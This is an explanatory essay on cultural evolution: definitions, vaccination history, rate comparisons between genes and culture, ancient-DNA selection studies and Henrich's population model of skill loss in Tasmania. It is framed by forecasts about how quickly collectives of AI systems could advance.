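# Cultural evolution, organisations as agents, and how fast collectives of AI systems could evolve

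## The argument and its basic terms

Cultural evolution is change over time in what people learn from one another, such as languages, skills, norms, tools and rules. People differ in what they know, they pass part of it on, and some of what they pass on spreads further than the rest. The modern study of cultural evolution goes back to the psychologist Donald Campbell, who in the 1960s described the growth of ideas, and then of societies, as blind variation followed by selective retention. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman in 1981, and Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson in 1985, developed its mathematical theory.

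Several recent writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have used the theory to predict how AI will develop. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make nearly the whole argument in a few pages in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They think the familiar picture of the "singularity", in which one machine improves itself until it far outstrips humanity, is almost certainly wrong, and they expect a growing society of people and AI systems instead. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is longer and more guarded. It treats large collectives of AI systems as one of four routes to superhuman AI, alongside more computing power, new kinds of algorithm, and recursive improvement (AI systems helping to produce better AI systems, which then help more). *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) reaches a forecast close to that of Evans and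 his co-authors, but for a different reason. It argues that a system that works only on itself learns nothing new about the outside world, so its self-improvement brings diminishing returns, and that a network of people and machines is the likelier source of greater intelligence.

### Four claims

Put together from these works and from the biology they draw on, the argument runs as follows.

1. Human capabilities have grown mainly through culture and institutions, and only slightly through changes in individual biology.
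2. The carriers of that growth are largely groups.
3. Some organised groups, such as firms, associations and governments, are intelligent agents.
4. AI collectives (many AI agents, copies or different systems, that exchange information and divide work) share the features that made cultural evolution fast, and have more of them.

The economist Timothy Waring and the ecologist Zachary Wood defend the claims about culture and groups most boldly. Their 2021 literature review, *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, concludes that culture is probably driving human evolution and that it does so mainly through culturally organised groups. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to a journal's theme issue, acknowledges that some researchers disagree, rejecting the idea that culture now bypasses genetic evolution,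 but adds that even they would grant culture a crucial part in the development of human societies.

Genewein and colleagues base their claim that groups can be agents on the work of the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who hold that a group can have beliefs and aims distinct from those of its members. They also call it plausible that the cultural evolution of AI would "eventually" outpace human cultural evolution, because many AI instances could share experience directly, while people must compress theirs into words. This second claim is about superintelligent systems, which could outperform large groups of human experts in virtually every field, not current products.

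### The terms

Culture is information that people acquire from others by teaching, imitation or other social learning, and that affects what they do. The wording comes from Richerson and Boyd, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007, last revised 2023) calls it fairly typical of the field. A bread recipe learned from a grandmother is culture, but a baker's private discovery that her oven burns things at the back becomes culture only once she tells somebody. When researchers in this field speak of a whole population's culture, such as "Cornish culture", they mostly use the phrase as a summary of what the individual members know.

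An institution is a lasting set of shared rules and roles. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) adopts the economist Douglass North's definition of institutions as the constraints people devise to structure their dealings with each other, from constitutions to unwritten conventions. A bus-stop queue is a small institution with a rule (first come, first on) and roles (the person in front, the person behind), and it works no matter who turns up. Evans and colleagues make the same point about a courtroom, which functions because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are defined roles that different people can fill.

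The bus company is an organisation, which is a group with members, roles and a way of making decisions. Unlike the queue, it can raise the fare. Everyday speech uses the same words for institutions and organisations, since "the court" may mean the rules and slots or the particular people who sit in a building and decide cases. Culture and institutions also overlap, because people learn the rules of an institution from each other. But *What General Intelligence Requires* points out that either can occur without the other: a school may fail to teach its pupils anything, and parents pass lullabies on to their children without any formal institution.

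Selection occurs when variants differ, when people (or organisms) pass them on, and when some spread more than others because of how they differ. It does not require genes. Darwin applied the idea to words, and agreed with the linguist Max Müller that shorter and easier forms tend to replace others. For example, "omnibus" became "bus". *Trust and Cooperation* quotes an example from Richerson and Boyd: a belief that helps its holders survive or gain standing spreads because other people have more occasion to imitate them, while a belief that leads to early death tends to vanish.

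An agent is a system that represents its surroundings, has goals, and uses those representations to pursue its goals. A dog that runs to the kitchen when it hears the tin opener is an agent, but a river flowing to the sea is not, because it has no representations or goals. A group agent is an organised group that meets these conditions itself, not just through its members. The argument's claim that a firm is an intelligent agent therefore has two parts, that the firm is an agent and that it is good at solving problems, and someone could accept either without the other.

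### Smallpox as a worked case

The spread of vaccination is a good place to watch these processes separately, because several of them took part and left dates.

Farming people in eighteenth-century England believed that anyone who had caught cowpox, a mild disease of cattle, would not catch smallpox. In 1796 the physician Edward Jenner tested this belief by infecting a boy with cowpox and exposing him to smallpox some weeks later. The boy stayed well. Jenner's test is an example of individual learning, which means learning by direct contact with the world. But he had learned of the belief from others, and deliberate infection with smallpox was already an established medical practice. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, whose definitions the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, accepts that social and individual learning overlap and that what a human being learns is rarely free of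 other people's influence.

Jenner published his method of vaccination in 1798, and within a few years practitioners in Europe and the Americas were using it. The method spread by cultural transmission, since a doctor who had never seen an infected cow could learn it from a pamphlet or a colleague and teach it to another doctor.

Institutions also acted against smallpox. Parliament made the vaccination of infants compulsory in England and Wales in 1853, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, after an intensified campaign that began in 1967. Copying between doctors would not have been enough to eradicate it, because somebody had to count cases, pay vaccinators and send them to the places where outbreaks persisted. A 2021 news release on Waring and Wood's work, *Researchers: Culture drives human evolution more than genetics*, likens an effective national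 epidemic programme to an immune system for the whole country. The comparison fits the coordination reasonably well, but it leaves open whether such a programme involves agency, since an immune system can fight an infection without any view of what it is doing.

Vaccination works without genetic change, so a child of vaccinated parents needs her own dose. Populations can also respond to disease genetically. *Food Security and Nutrition as the Neglected Missing Links in Cultural Evolution* reports that the haemoglobin S gene may persist because people with one copy of it resist malaria. Plague led to both kinds of response. Geneticists can still find effects of the fourteenth-century epidemic in survivors' descendants, as ScienceAlert notes, while the cures came from medicine. A protective gene becomes common only over generations, as people without it die or have fewer surviving children,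 whereas a procedure can spread among people who are already alive.

### How the claims come apart

Each of the four claims can be true while the next is false.

Waring and Wood think groups have had their own role in the growth of human ability, because human culture varies between groups more than human genes do, and because a growing share of what keeps people alive (food production, defence, education, health care) consists of things that only groups can organise. This is a finding about history and doesn't follow from the usual definition of culture, which locates it in individuals. Under that definition, all growth in human ability could have come through culture passed from one person to another, as when a potter teaches an apprentice, who improves the glaze and teaches someone else. Groups would then have been only the places where these people lived.

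Groups can also carry knowledge without being agents. English speakers collectively maintain a vocabulary that no single speaker has mastered, but as a group they have no goals and make no decisions. Evans and colleagues describe a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their function in the wider economy, and write that the accounting system "was functionally more intelligent than he was." That may be true, but an accounting system can outdo its clerk without having aims of its own. The example therefore supports the claim that groups and their institutions carry human capability, but doesn't show that groups are agents.

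Even if some firms are agents, AI collectives might lack the diversity of human groups. People in an organisation have different training and make different mistakes, and part of the benefit of working together comes from those differences. If a thousand copies of one language model have the same blind spot, fast communication between them will not remove it. Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open question how far a collective made of one model, perhaps with varied instructions, can benefit in the way human groups do.

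The forecast that AI collectives will evolve quickly depends more on the claim about culture than on the claim about group agency. If human ability had risen mostly through better brains, human history would be a reason to expect progress to come from better individual machines rather than from collectives. But someone who regards corporate agency as a figure of speech can still accept the forecast, because copying and sharing do not depend on whether the group has goals. Group agency matters for a different prediction, that such collectives will act as single strategic players, for example as fully automated corporations.

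The conclusion that no single machine will leap ahead also needs a premise missing from the list, that AI will advance by the route humans took. Evans and colleagues state this as a condition ("If AI development follows the path of previous major evolutionary transitions"). Genewein and colleagues give a reason to doubt it. Humans could not rewrite their own genes as they went along, but AI systems have rapid and fine-grained access to their equivalent, their code. Redesign could therefore matter much more for AI than genetic change has for humans since our species began. A single system could still pull ahead through redesign even if all four claims are correct.

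### Three meanings of "evolution"

Much confusion in this debate comes from the verb "to evolve", which people use to mean any gradual change, change by selection, or improvement.

In the loosest sense, anything that changes over time evolves, including a skyline or the house rules of a card game. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses a definition close to this, in which culture evolves whenever socially learned information varies and changes over time in response to various factors. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2009) uses a stricter definition. A shift in the distribution of cultural traits does not by itself show that culture evolves, because that depends on the mechanism behind the shift.

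Selection is one such mechanism, and its presence needs evidence. First names come and go, but a model by Hahn and Bentley in which parents copy names at random matches the changing popularity of American baby names reasonably well, with no name having any advantage over another. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, whose scheme the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, therefore arrange explanations of cultural change from permissive to strict:

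- populational explanations track how common different ideas or practices are over time;
- evolutionary ones explain today's distribution by the distribution just before it;
- selectional ones add that some variants spread because they suit local demands better;
- replicator ones add that the variants make copies of themselves much as genes do.

Few researchers now defend the strictest kind, and most work within the populational framework. Fracchia and Lewontin reject the enterprise more broadly. They hold that culture has no counterpart to biological reproduction and natural selection, and that the Darwinian scheme leaves out the power relations that explain why societies change. Part of this disagreement is about definitions. The essay *Hanging On To The Edges* (2017) notes that genes and culture are partly alike, and that whether cultural change counts as Darwinian depends on how broadly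 the term is defined. The rest concerns what a forecaster can infer. For this argument, cultural evolution must mean change in the mix of socially learned information through variation, transmission and selection. Large changes in a body of information are not in themselves a reason to expect anyone to become more capable.

In 1877, the American anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan equated evolution with improvement, ranking societies on a ladder of seven stages from "lower savagery" to "civilization". According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, social scientists of the early twentieth century turned away from evolution partly because they mistook it for inevitable progress through fixed stages, when it actually branches like a tree. Waring and Wood are confident in the power of culture, but they don't equate evolution with improvement either. "Evolution can create both good solutions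 and brutal outcomes", Wood says in the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*.

### Why faster need not mean better

Selection favours whatever spreads, even if it harms the people who spread it. For example, Waring and Wood note in their preprint, *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, that agriculture sped up the growth of complex, hierarchical societies while health and nutrition declined in the first generations of farmers. Even so, organised and well-armed agricultural states spread around most of the world.

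A practice can even spread while helping neither individuals nor their group. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, when people copy the prestigious, displays of prestige, such as enormous mansions, may escalate without limit. Biologists measure success by the number of surviving descendants, and culture sometimes fails by that measure too, as when prosperous societies adopt habits that lower their birth rates. *Not by Selection Alone* describes the joint product of genes and culture as adaptive but "occasionally maladaptive". Lower fertility may be what the people concerned want, which is one more reason to ask "better for whom, and by what measure?" before calling any change an advance.

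Faster evolution does not change this. If agriculture had spread across the continents in a century, the first farmers would have been no better fed, and their neighbours would have had less time to adjust. A fast process can discard a harmful practice sooner, but only if something selects against the harm. People sometimes do select against it. *Did Down‐Regulated Instincts Enable Human Gene‐Culture Coevolution?* objects to the convenient assumption that cultural evolution is "inexorable and amoral", and cites recent efforts to protect cultures and species for their own sake. Likewise, if the developers of AI collectives keep whichever agents finish the most tasks, rapid evolution will produce agents that finish tasks. Any benefit to the people around them will depend on which tasks those are and on what the developers did not measure.

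## Cultural and genetic inheritance compared

The claim that human ability has grown mainly through culture depends partly on how fast culture evolves compared with genes. The two differ in where new variants come from, who passes them to whom, how faithfully they are copied, and why some spread. Most of these differences make culture evolve faster, though by less than people tend to assume.

### From variation to selection

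New genetic variants arise by mutation, which is mostly random, and a mutation is no more likely to happen because it would be useful. Waring and Wood put the rate at about one mutation a year for every two billion letters of DNA. Culture also changes by accident, as when someone mishears a word, but people change what they have learned on purpose too, which researchers call guided variation. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) gives the example of fishermen who adapt their hooks to the local fish. They try hooks out, but they also imagine beforehand how a given shape and size will work, so they reject many bad designs without trying them.

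A child gets genes once, from two parents, without any choice. But the child learns from parents, other adults and friends, and can combine what several of them do and choose whom to follow.

Genetic inheritance is more faithful than cultural inheritance. Cells copy DNA physically, and the child receives the copy itself. Nobody can move a memory from one brain to another, so a learner has to watch or listen and then work out how to do the task. Mistakes are common, but a teacher can notice and correct them. Waring and Wood think that such correction makes cultural transmission quite faithful in some domains.

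Natural selection acts on culture as well as genes, since a custom can kill the people who follow it. But people can also adopt and abandon customs during their lives, which they can't do with genes. A surgeon, for example, can give up a technique after reading one unfavourable report on it.

### The rate equation

To compare the speed of the two systems, Waring and Wood start from the breeder's equation, which animal and plant breeders use to predict how far a trait will shift in one generation. They divide it by the length of a generation:

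change per year = heritability × selection differential / generation time

or, in symbols, ΔZ = h²S/G.

The selection differential, S, measures how far the people who pass on a trait differ from the population average. For genes these people are the parents, and for culture they are whoever others learn from. The preprint describes S as the change from one generation to the next, but in the standard equation that change is the product h²S. Waring and Wood argue that learning from many people lowers S in culture, because it brings learners nearer the average, but that seeking out skilled people to learn from raises it. They expect the second effect to be stronger in many domains.

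In genetics, heritability (h²) is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences whose effects simply add up, and which therefore pass predictably from parent to child. Its cultural counterpart is the share that comes from differences in what people have learned from others.

In genetic inheritance, generation time (G) is the average age of parents when their children are born. In cultural inheritance, it is the average time between learning something and passing it on. People may pass on a joke within an evening, but a surgical skill only after ten years. In Waring and Wood's 2021 review, genetic generation time is two to three decades, while cultural generation time ranges from seconds to decades.

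Spear-throwing, for example, depends on both build and technique. Suppose the standard deviation of throwing distance is 10 metres, the people who pass on their way of throwing beat the average by 3 metres (0.3 standard deviations), and heritability is 0.3. The next generation then throws 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 standard deviations further on average, or 90 centimetres.

If the advantage comes from build and is inherited genetically, with a generation time of 25 years, the average rises by 0.0036 standard deviations, or 3.6 centimetres, a year. If it comes from technique, and people teach it a year after learning it, the average rises by 0.09 standard deviations, or 90 centimetres, a year. A gain of one standard deviation therefore takes about 280 years through genes and 11 through teaching. Cultural change would still be faster with much poorer transmission, since its heritability would have to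 fall from 0.3 to 0.012 for the two rates to match.

Waring and Wood offer the equation as a heuristic, and it should be treated only as one. If the cultural rate held for a thousand years, the average throw would lengthen by 900 metres. In reality the gains would shrink, because once everybody has learned the better technique, selection has no differences left to act on.

Heritability also changes with circumstances. If one coach trained the whole population, technique would stop varying and build would account for more of the remaining differences, so genetic heritability would rise without any change in the genes. *Cultural evolution of genetic heritability* (Muthukrishna, Spicer and Uchiyama, 2021) is about this kind of dependence.

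A short generation time also does not guarantee fast cultural evolution. Early toolmakers could presumably learn a technique and show it to someone else many times in a lifetime, yet their stone tools stayed the same for nearly two million years, according to Waring and Wood's review. Archaeologists suspect that genes limited the toolmakers' overall capacity for culture, and passing techniques on quickly does little for learners who cannot retain improvements.

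The equation's oddest omission is a term for guided variation. Suppose every thrower practised, gained a metre and taught the improved throw to others, and all were equally likely to be teachers. The average distance would rise, but S would be zero, so the equation would give no change. It therefore leaves out the deliberate innovation that Waring and Wood themselves count among culture's advantages.

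### What the measurements show

Until 2012 the evidence that culture evolves faster than biology was anecdotal, and some anecdotes suggested the opposite. Japanese smiths made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years, while the bodies of Darwin's finches in the Galápagos change from year to year. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, made the first systematic comparison. He collected 573 rates of change from the archaeological record, most of them North American, for features such as the length of arrowheads, the thickness of pots and window glass, and the diameter of clay pipe stems. He compared them with 503 rates of change in the bodies of living and fossil animals.

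Perreault measured rates of change in darwins. One darwin is growth or shrinkage by a factor of *e* (about 2.72) in a million years. The technologies averaged 4,709 darwins and the animals 3,187, but comparing these averages is unfair because measured rates fall as the interval between measurements grows. For example, a hemline that rises one year and drops back the next shows rapid change when measured every year but none when measured every two years. Perreault therefore worked out how rates depend on the interval for each kind of trait, and compared the two kinds over equal intervals.

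| Interval | Typical change in animal bodies | Typical change in technologies |
|---|---|---|
| About a month | 1% | 1% |
| One year | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 years | 6% | 42% |

Technologies change about one and a half times as fast as animals over a year, and nearly six times as fast over a thousand years. Both figures are far below the factor of 25 in the spear-throwing example, but the comparison is loose because many of the animals have much shorter generations than people. When Perreault recalculated the rates per generation, counting 20 years for humans and leaving out the fossils, culture changed faster at every interval.

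The effect of the interval also weakens a popular argument that cultural change has accelerated. Archaeologists usually measure older changes over longer intervals, which makes change in the distant past look slower than it was. Perreault thinks this explains at least part of the apparent acceleration in material culture.

His data cover only the dimensions of objects, and he doesn't claim that norms, institutions or political structures change at the same pace. He also kept to populations that stayed in one place, because a sudden change in the archaeological record can mean that new people had arrived. He notes that this restriction probably left out some of the fastest cultural change.

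A later study by the evolutionary biologist Armand Leroi and his colleagues seemed to find the opposite. They tracked the traits of 17,094 American chart songs, 2,210 car models, 2,203 nineteenth-century novels and 170,577 articles from a medical journal, according to Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*. The traits changed at about the same pace as those of Darwin's finches, two moth species and a snail.

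But biologists had picked those animals in the hope of watching evolution happen within decades, and Leroi's team treat them as close to the upper limit for organisms. Culture can evolve at the same rate as the fastest animals and still evolve faster than most others, including humans. Leroi thinks songs evolve slowly because listeners like what they know. Guitar rock goes out of fashion and comes back, so music changes a lot but with little net effect. His team accept that some technologies may evolve faster than organisms, and together the two studies suggest that different parts of culture evolve at different speeds.

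### Copying or reconstruction

Cultural heritability presupposes that learners end up with something close to what the people they learned from had. The anthropologist Dan Sperber and others object that learners mostly rebuild ideas rather than copy them. Claidière and colleagues point out that a child can imitate the sound of the word "dog" but not its meaning, because she can't see it. She has to work out from one or two terriers that the word covers all dogs and no cats. Similarly, a student whose lecturer misspells a word on the board will probably write it correctly in her notes.

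Rebuilding can make culture more stable than copying would, provided that people rebuild in the same way. Human colour vision makes certain shades stand out, so children who hear "red" used of various things settle on much the same typical red. It does not single out a typical crimson, and people's ideas of crimson differ more. Claidière and colleagues call a point of convergence like the typical red an "attractor". Sperber had concluded in 1996 that attractors are strong enough to swamp any effect of selection between variants.

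Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, reply that the conclusion doesn't follow even if the premises are true. They use the Price equation, a general accounting rule for change in any population:

w̄Δx̄ = Cov(w, x) + E(wΔx)

Here *x* is the idea a person holds, expressed as a number, and *w* is how likely others are to learn from that person. The left side is the change in the population's average idea, multiplied by the average of *w*. The first term on the right is selection, which is positive if people with a high *x* attract more learners. The second term is the change in the idea as learners rebuild it. This term can also represent guided variation, which the breeder's equation leaves out.

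One of Henrich and Boyd's examples comes from Illinois, where most share-cropping contracts either split the crop equally or give the landowner twice the farmer's share. The variable *x* is 0 for the equal split and 1 for the two-to-one split. Both are attractors, because simple ratios are easy to remember and people tend to mistake a messy ratio for one of the two. Henrich and Boyd simulated 200 people whose ideas initially lay anywhere between 0 and 1. At each step, a learner who observed a value below 0.6 moved halfway towards 0, and one who observed a higher value moved halfway towards 1. Selection favoured high values but was ten times weaker than the attractors, with a strength of 0.05 against 0.5.

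The attractors had the most effect at first, and soon nearly everyone held one of the two simple ideas. After that, the attractors only kept people at the idea they already held. The weak preference for high values then determined the outcome, and the population shifted to two to one in favour of the high-value idea, although about 60% had started on the low side. Strong reconstruction had turned a continuum of ideas into two distinct variants, which selection could act on much as it acts on genes.

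The result holds only if there are at least two attractors. If there is only one, as perhaps with "red", everybody converges on it and no variation is left for selection to act on. In small populations, the group can also end up with the less favoured idea by chance.

Henrich and Boyd's second model shows that a population can preserve an idea well even when individuals copy it badly. Claidière and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. People may learn from several others and average out their errors. For example, someone who has heard a tune from twenty singers will probably get it right even if each singer makes a mistake somewhere. Alternatively, people may all prefer to learn from the same few individuals.

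The two camps have since moved closer. Claidière and colleagues now treat selection as a special case of attraction rather than a rival to it. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about?*, describe the dispute as one over how far transmission preserves ideas and how far it transforms them, and think much of it comes from misunderstanding. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, still sees a real difference. He thinks culture spreads mainly through argument, deliberate communication and selective trust, none of which has to aim at faithful copying.

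Henrich and Boyd are right that reconstruction doesn't rule out selection. Only empirical evidence can show how much of culture has several attractors and how much has one. The answer also affects how fast culture can evolve, because an attractor that keeps a tradition stable will pull improvements back toward it as well as mistakes.

### How fast transmission spreads harm

Selection can favour a harmful practice at any speed, but the ways culture spreads add to the danger. A gene that kills its carriers before they have children disappears with them, so inheritance from parents puts some limit on harm that is absent when habits pass between friends. Suppose a habit makes people ill after twenty years, and everyone who has it passes it to one new person each year. Starting with one person, about a million people have the habit by the time the first falls ill. Smoking spread in roughly this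 way, decades ahead of the lung disease.

With a generation time of 25 years, the same habit would barely have spread beyond the family before its effects were clear. A short generation time helps both good and bad practices spread, but it most helps those whose harms appear late.

People often respond to such harm with further cultural changes. Waring and Wood's preprint gives several examples. Farming produced surplus calories and obesity, and societies responded with dieticians and food regulations. Artificial light disturbed people's sleep, and they began using blinds and sleeping pills. These remedies arrive far sooner than any genetic adaptation could, but they still come after the damage, and some treat only its symptoms.

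### Genes under selection since farming began

Genes have kept evolving alongside culture, and culture has often directed their evolution. The standard example is lactase persistence. Babies digest lactose, the sugar in milk, with an enzyme called lactase. Most people make much less of it after childhood, but some carry genetic variants that keep them producing it for life. The review *Darwin in Mind* says there is "little doubt" that dairy farming created the conditions in which these variants spread.

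This is gene-culture coevolution because genes and culture influenced each other. Keeping dairy animals made the variants useful, and a population that can digest milk has more reason to keep dairy animals. Starch may be a similar case, since people from populations with starchy diets have, on average, more copies of the gene for amylase, an enzyme in saliva that breaks starch down. But culture can also make genetic change unnecessary. Waring and Wood give the examples of lactase pills and non-dairy foods, which let people without the variants cope in societies where dairy is common.

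Ancient DNA now lets geneticists follow such changes as they happened. The largest study so far is *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026), from David Reich's laboratory at Harvard. It uses 15,836 ancient genomes from Europe and the Near East, 10,016 of them new, and 6,438 modern ones.

The main difficulty in such work is migration, which changes how common a variant is without any selection. Akbari and colleagues accounted for this by measuring how closely each person was related to every other. They then tested, for each of 9.7 million variants, whether knowing when people lived helped predict the variant's frequency beyond what their ancestry predicted. They counted a steady trend over time that ancestry could not explain as evidence of selection.

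One study found 479 places in the genome where selection over the last ten thousand years was more than 99% probable. Earlier scans of this kind had found at most 21. A variant that greatly raises the risk of coeliac disease went from almost nothing to about 20% in 4,000 years, presumably because it protected people against some infection. Another variant, which gives people with two copies a high risk of tuberculosis, rose to about 9% and then fell back to 3%. Selection on genes related to immunity and inflammation grew stronger in the Bronze Age. The study suggests that the causes may have been new diets, larger populations and life close to domesticated animals, all of which are products of culture.

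Genetic change was still slow. At the median strength of selection that Akbari and colleagues report, a variant takes about ten thousand years to spread from 10% to a third of the population. The larger shifts they found in combinations of variants were around one standard deviation over the same period, or 0.0001 standard deviations a year. That is a thirty-sixth of the genetic rate in the spear-throwing example, though the comparison is rough because these are standard deviations of a genetic score, not of the trait itself. They estimate that selection in a consistent direction caused only about 2% of the change in variant frequencies, and that chance and fluctuating selection caused the rest.

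It is uncertain how many of the 479 signals later studies will confirm. Five earlier studies had reported 38 signals outside one complex immune region, and 20 of those did not reappear in the new analysis, mostly because the earlier studies had not fully allowed for the mixing of populations. Another review, *Unveiling recent and ongoing adaptive selection in human populations*, describes an apparent case of selection on fat metabolism in Native Americans that ancient DNA showed to be largely an artefact.

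Akbari and colleagues' raw test scores were also well above what chance alone would produce, and they had to decide how much to scale them down. They set the threshold at the point beyond which stronger signals were no more likely to involve variants with known effects on living people. Simulations supported this choice, but a different threshold would give a different count.

Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, report only 31 signals of selection, from 7,244 people in five regions of the world. That doesn't refute the larger number, because their sample had fewer than half as many people, spread over several continents, which makes weak selection harder to detect. Fogarty and Otto (2024), in *Signatures of selection with cultural interference*, use models to show that cultural processes can alter the traces selection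 leaves in genomes, so researchers who ignore culture may misread them.

The most contentious results concern behaviour. Variants associated today with higher intelligence test scores became more common over ten thousand years, by 0.74 standard deviations, and those associated with more schooling by 0.63. The schooling result held up with genetic effects measured in East Asia, where the same errors from ancestry would not arise, and more weakly with effects measured within families.

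Which trait selection was acting on is much less clear. There are no measurements of intelligence from the Neolithic, and the variants overlap heavily with those that lower the risk of type 2 diabetes, so the advantage may have been related to food. Variants that predict smoking also declined, even though the region had no tobacco until the sixteenth century. Even if part of the signal reflects mental ability, most of it dates from more than 2,000 years ago, and selection in Iceland over the last century acted against the schooling variants.

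## How groups accumulate know-how

The early toolmakers' unchanging stone tools show that people can pass techniques on without improving them. When improvements appear and last until somebody builds on them, the result is cumulative culture, a stock of knowledge that grows over generations until it exceeds what any individual could invent alone.

### The ratchet

The psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues call the way human culture accumulates the "ratchet effect", after the toothed wheel with a catch that lets it turn forwards but not back. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* explains that each generation builds on what the previous one knew, keeping the changes that work better and dropping the rest. A bicycle mechanic, for example, inherits the wheel, the chain and the ball bearing without inventing any of them.

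A group's know-how can exceed what any one member remembers. *The origins of human cumulative culture* describes a community of BaYaka foragers in Congo who together know 32 medicinal plants, though no single member knows them all.

Researchers disagree about whether other apes have anything similar. In *The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures*, Tennie, Bandini and colleagues (2020) set out the hypothesis that ape traditions consist largely or entirely of behaviours each animal could work out for itself. If so, a ratchet could never start, because apes would not learn anything from one another that they couldn't work out alone. The experiment in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* counts against the strict version of this hypothesis, but copying one skill doesn't show that chimpanzees can improve it over many generations.

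### The collective brain

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, compare a society to a brain and its members to neurons. They argue that innovations don't require a genius, just as a thought doesn't require a particular neuron. A population's skill depends on both how clever its members are and how many of them exchange information.

One line of evidence is a 2007 study in which Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On tasks about the physical world, such as tracking hidden objects and comparing quantities, the children and the chimpanzees both averaged 68% and the orangutans 59%. On social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone, the children averaged 74%, the chimpanzees 36% and the orangutans 33%.

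So before they start school, children are far ahead of apes at learning from others but not at physical reasoning. Adults may still reason better than chimpanzees, since two-year-olds have most of their mental development ahead of them. In *Henrich’s The Secret of Our Success*, a review of Henrich's book, Collins (2016) adds that trained chimpanzees often beat people at recalling digits flashed on a screen, but he doesn't go so far as to accept that humans have no advantage in raw brain power.

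Henrich's book also describes European explorers who died in places where local people lived comfortably. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food at Cooper's Creek in the Australian interior. The local Yandruwandha people made cakes from nardoo, a fern. The explorers began to make their own but apparently left out steps for removing a substance that destroys vitamin B1, and they grew weaker while eating their fill. Both died, but their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. All 129 men on Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition died in the late 1840s, many of them on and around King William Island, where Inuit hunters had lived for centuries.

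Burke and Wills are a better example than Franklin's expedition, because Franklin's men came ashore in a party of about a hundred, on land that fed only small, scattered bands, and even skilled hunters might have starved. Both cases still show how hard it is to reinvent local knowledge quickly. Neither shows how many people it takes to build up such knowledge, which is the subject of Henrich's best-known model.

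### Henrich's model

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, imagines a community in which N people learn a craft, such as making nets. Each learner tries to copy the best net-maker of the previous generation. Copying usually loses something, so a typical learner's skill score ends up α points below the teacher's. But learners make different mistakes and try different things, so their scores vary, with a spread measured by β. Occasionally a lucky or inventive learner surpasses the teacher.

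Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail towards high scores. In this distribution the best of N results lies, on average, β(0.577 + ln N) above the peak of the curve, where ln is the natural logarithm. The rest takes three steps:

1. If the best old net-maker scores z, the learners' results peak at z − α.
2. The best learner therefore scores about z − α + β(0.577 + ln N).
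3. The top score has changed by −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

The average lies a fixed distance, β ln N, below the top score, so it changes by the same amount each generation:

Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The first term is the loss in copying, and the second is the gain from having many results to choose the best from. The two balance when N = e^(α/β − 0.577). In a smaller population the skill decays, and in a larger one it improves. The harder a skill is to copy, relative to the spread of results, the more learners it needs:

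| α/β | Learners needed to keep the skill |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 6 | 227 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,674 |
| 9 | 4,550 |

If 4,000 people learn two crafts, one with a ratio of 7 and the other with a ratio of 8, both crafts improve. If the number of learners falls to 800, the easier craft still gains 0.26β a generation, but the harder one loses 0.74β. A community can therefore get better at simple crafts while it forgets difficult ones, with no change in anyone's intelligence. The decline need not end in losing the craft entirely, since people can settle on a simpler technique they can sustain.

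Variety helps in this model even when most of it is mistakes, because learners in the next generation copy only the best result. Each additional learner helps less than the last, since doubling the number of learners always adds 0.69β, whether from 100 to 200 or from one million to two million.

In real communities, many children learn from their parents, who are rarely the most skilled people in the community. Henrich adds such learners to the model and finds that they slow the change without altering the critical population. But his formula implies that children who copy their parents lose no skill on average. If they lose as much as other learners do, the critical population rises.

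### What happened in Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain the history of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. European visitors later found about 4,000 people there, and Henrich estimates that 800 to 1,000 of them were potential learners of a given craft. The Tasmanians' toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more.

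Some of the difference seems to have come from loss. Tasmanians had made bone tools for many thousands of years. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers 7,000 years old, but only one for every fifteen in layers 4,000 years old. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools became somewhat finer over the same period, as the model would predict if they were easier to copy than bone tools.

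To test whether the Tasmanians had no use for what they gave up, Henrich compares them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, who lived in a similar but harsher climate and also hunted seals and birds. The Fuegians had bows, fishing nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing. They had also stayed in contact with larger populations to the north.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute the record of what Tasmanians lost. They say that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and grinding the end. But Tasmanians went on weaving baskets and building bark canoes. Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, while Henrich calls them crude rafts.

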